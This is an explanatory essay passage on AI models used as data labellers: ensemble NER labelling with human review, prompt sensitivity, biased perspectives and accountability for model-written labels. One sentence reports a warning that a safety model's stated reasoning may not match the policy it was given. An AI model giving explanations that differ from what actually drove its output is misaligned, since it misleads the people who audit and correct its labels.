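For labels with a clear definition, AI annotators can be very cheap and accurate. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes using three to five freely downloadable models to mark names in text, such as people, organisations and software tools. Each model labelled the same text, and a version of the Dawid–Skene model combined their answers. The combined labels were as accurate as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one small dataset and more accurate on another, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. A person then spent 10 to 20 minutes reviewing the most uncertain cases, which left 50% to 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol had made.

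Honnibal's company sells annotation tools, so it benefits if the method succeeds. The result is still plausible, because people's values rarely affect whether they label "Paris" a place name. The method uses human effort where the models are least certain, but it can miss mistakes that all the models share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat one another's errors, as annotators do when they follow the same guide.

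Models are also more consistent than crowd workers, whose labels can be affected by fatigue, fear of a ban or the need for money. The requester can rerun a model on the whole dataset after changing a definition. Its instructions are explicit, so anyone with the prompt and the same version of the model can check how it labels a post, whereas nobody can reconstruct a crowd worker's reasoning years later. But the results can change considerably with the prompt, as Reiter and colleagues found for hate speech. A requester could try several prompts and keep the one with the most convenient results, and the consistency of the labels could hide that choice.

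Critics worry more about whose views a model's labels represent. Munir and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured the perspective of managers over that of the people affected by a decision, and in which models underestimated the hostility of remarks about disabled people that members of that community recognised as hostile. If developers train new models on such labels, those models could have the same blind spots. A small group of similar human annotators can have blind spots too, but a requester can recruit different people. Adding more models may not bring in different views, because the models may share most of their training data.

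It is also hard to tell whose judgment a model's label reflects. If a model labels the post about journalists "offensive", the label may reflect the requester's prompt, the developer's written standard, the preferences of annotators who helped train the model, or text written by millions of strangers. The requester could ask a human annotator such as R5 for her reasons and learn that she had worked as a reporter. A model can also give a reason, but OpenAI warned that gpt-oss-safeguard's stated reasoning may not match the policy it was given.

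A majority vote has no single author, and requesters have long accepted responsibility for labels they did not write. They can also reasonably be expected to answer for labels written by an AI model, because they chose the model, the prompt and how the labels are used. To do so, they would need to record the exact model and prompt, mark which labels came from a model, and separate the judgments people made on their own from those they made after seeing a model's suggestion.
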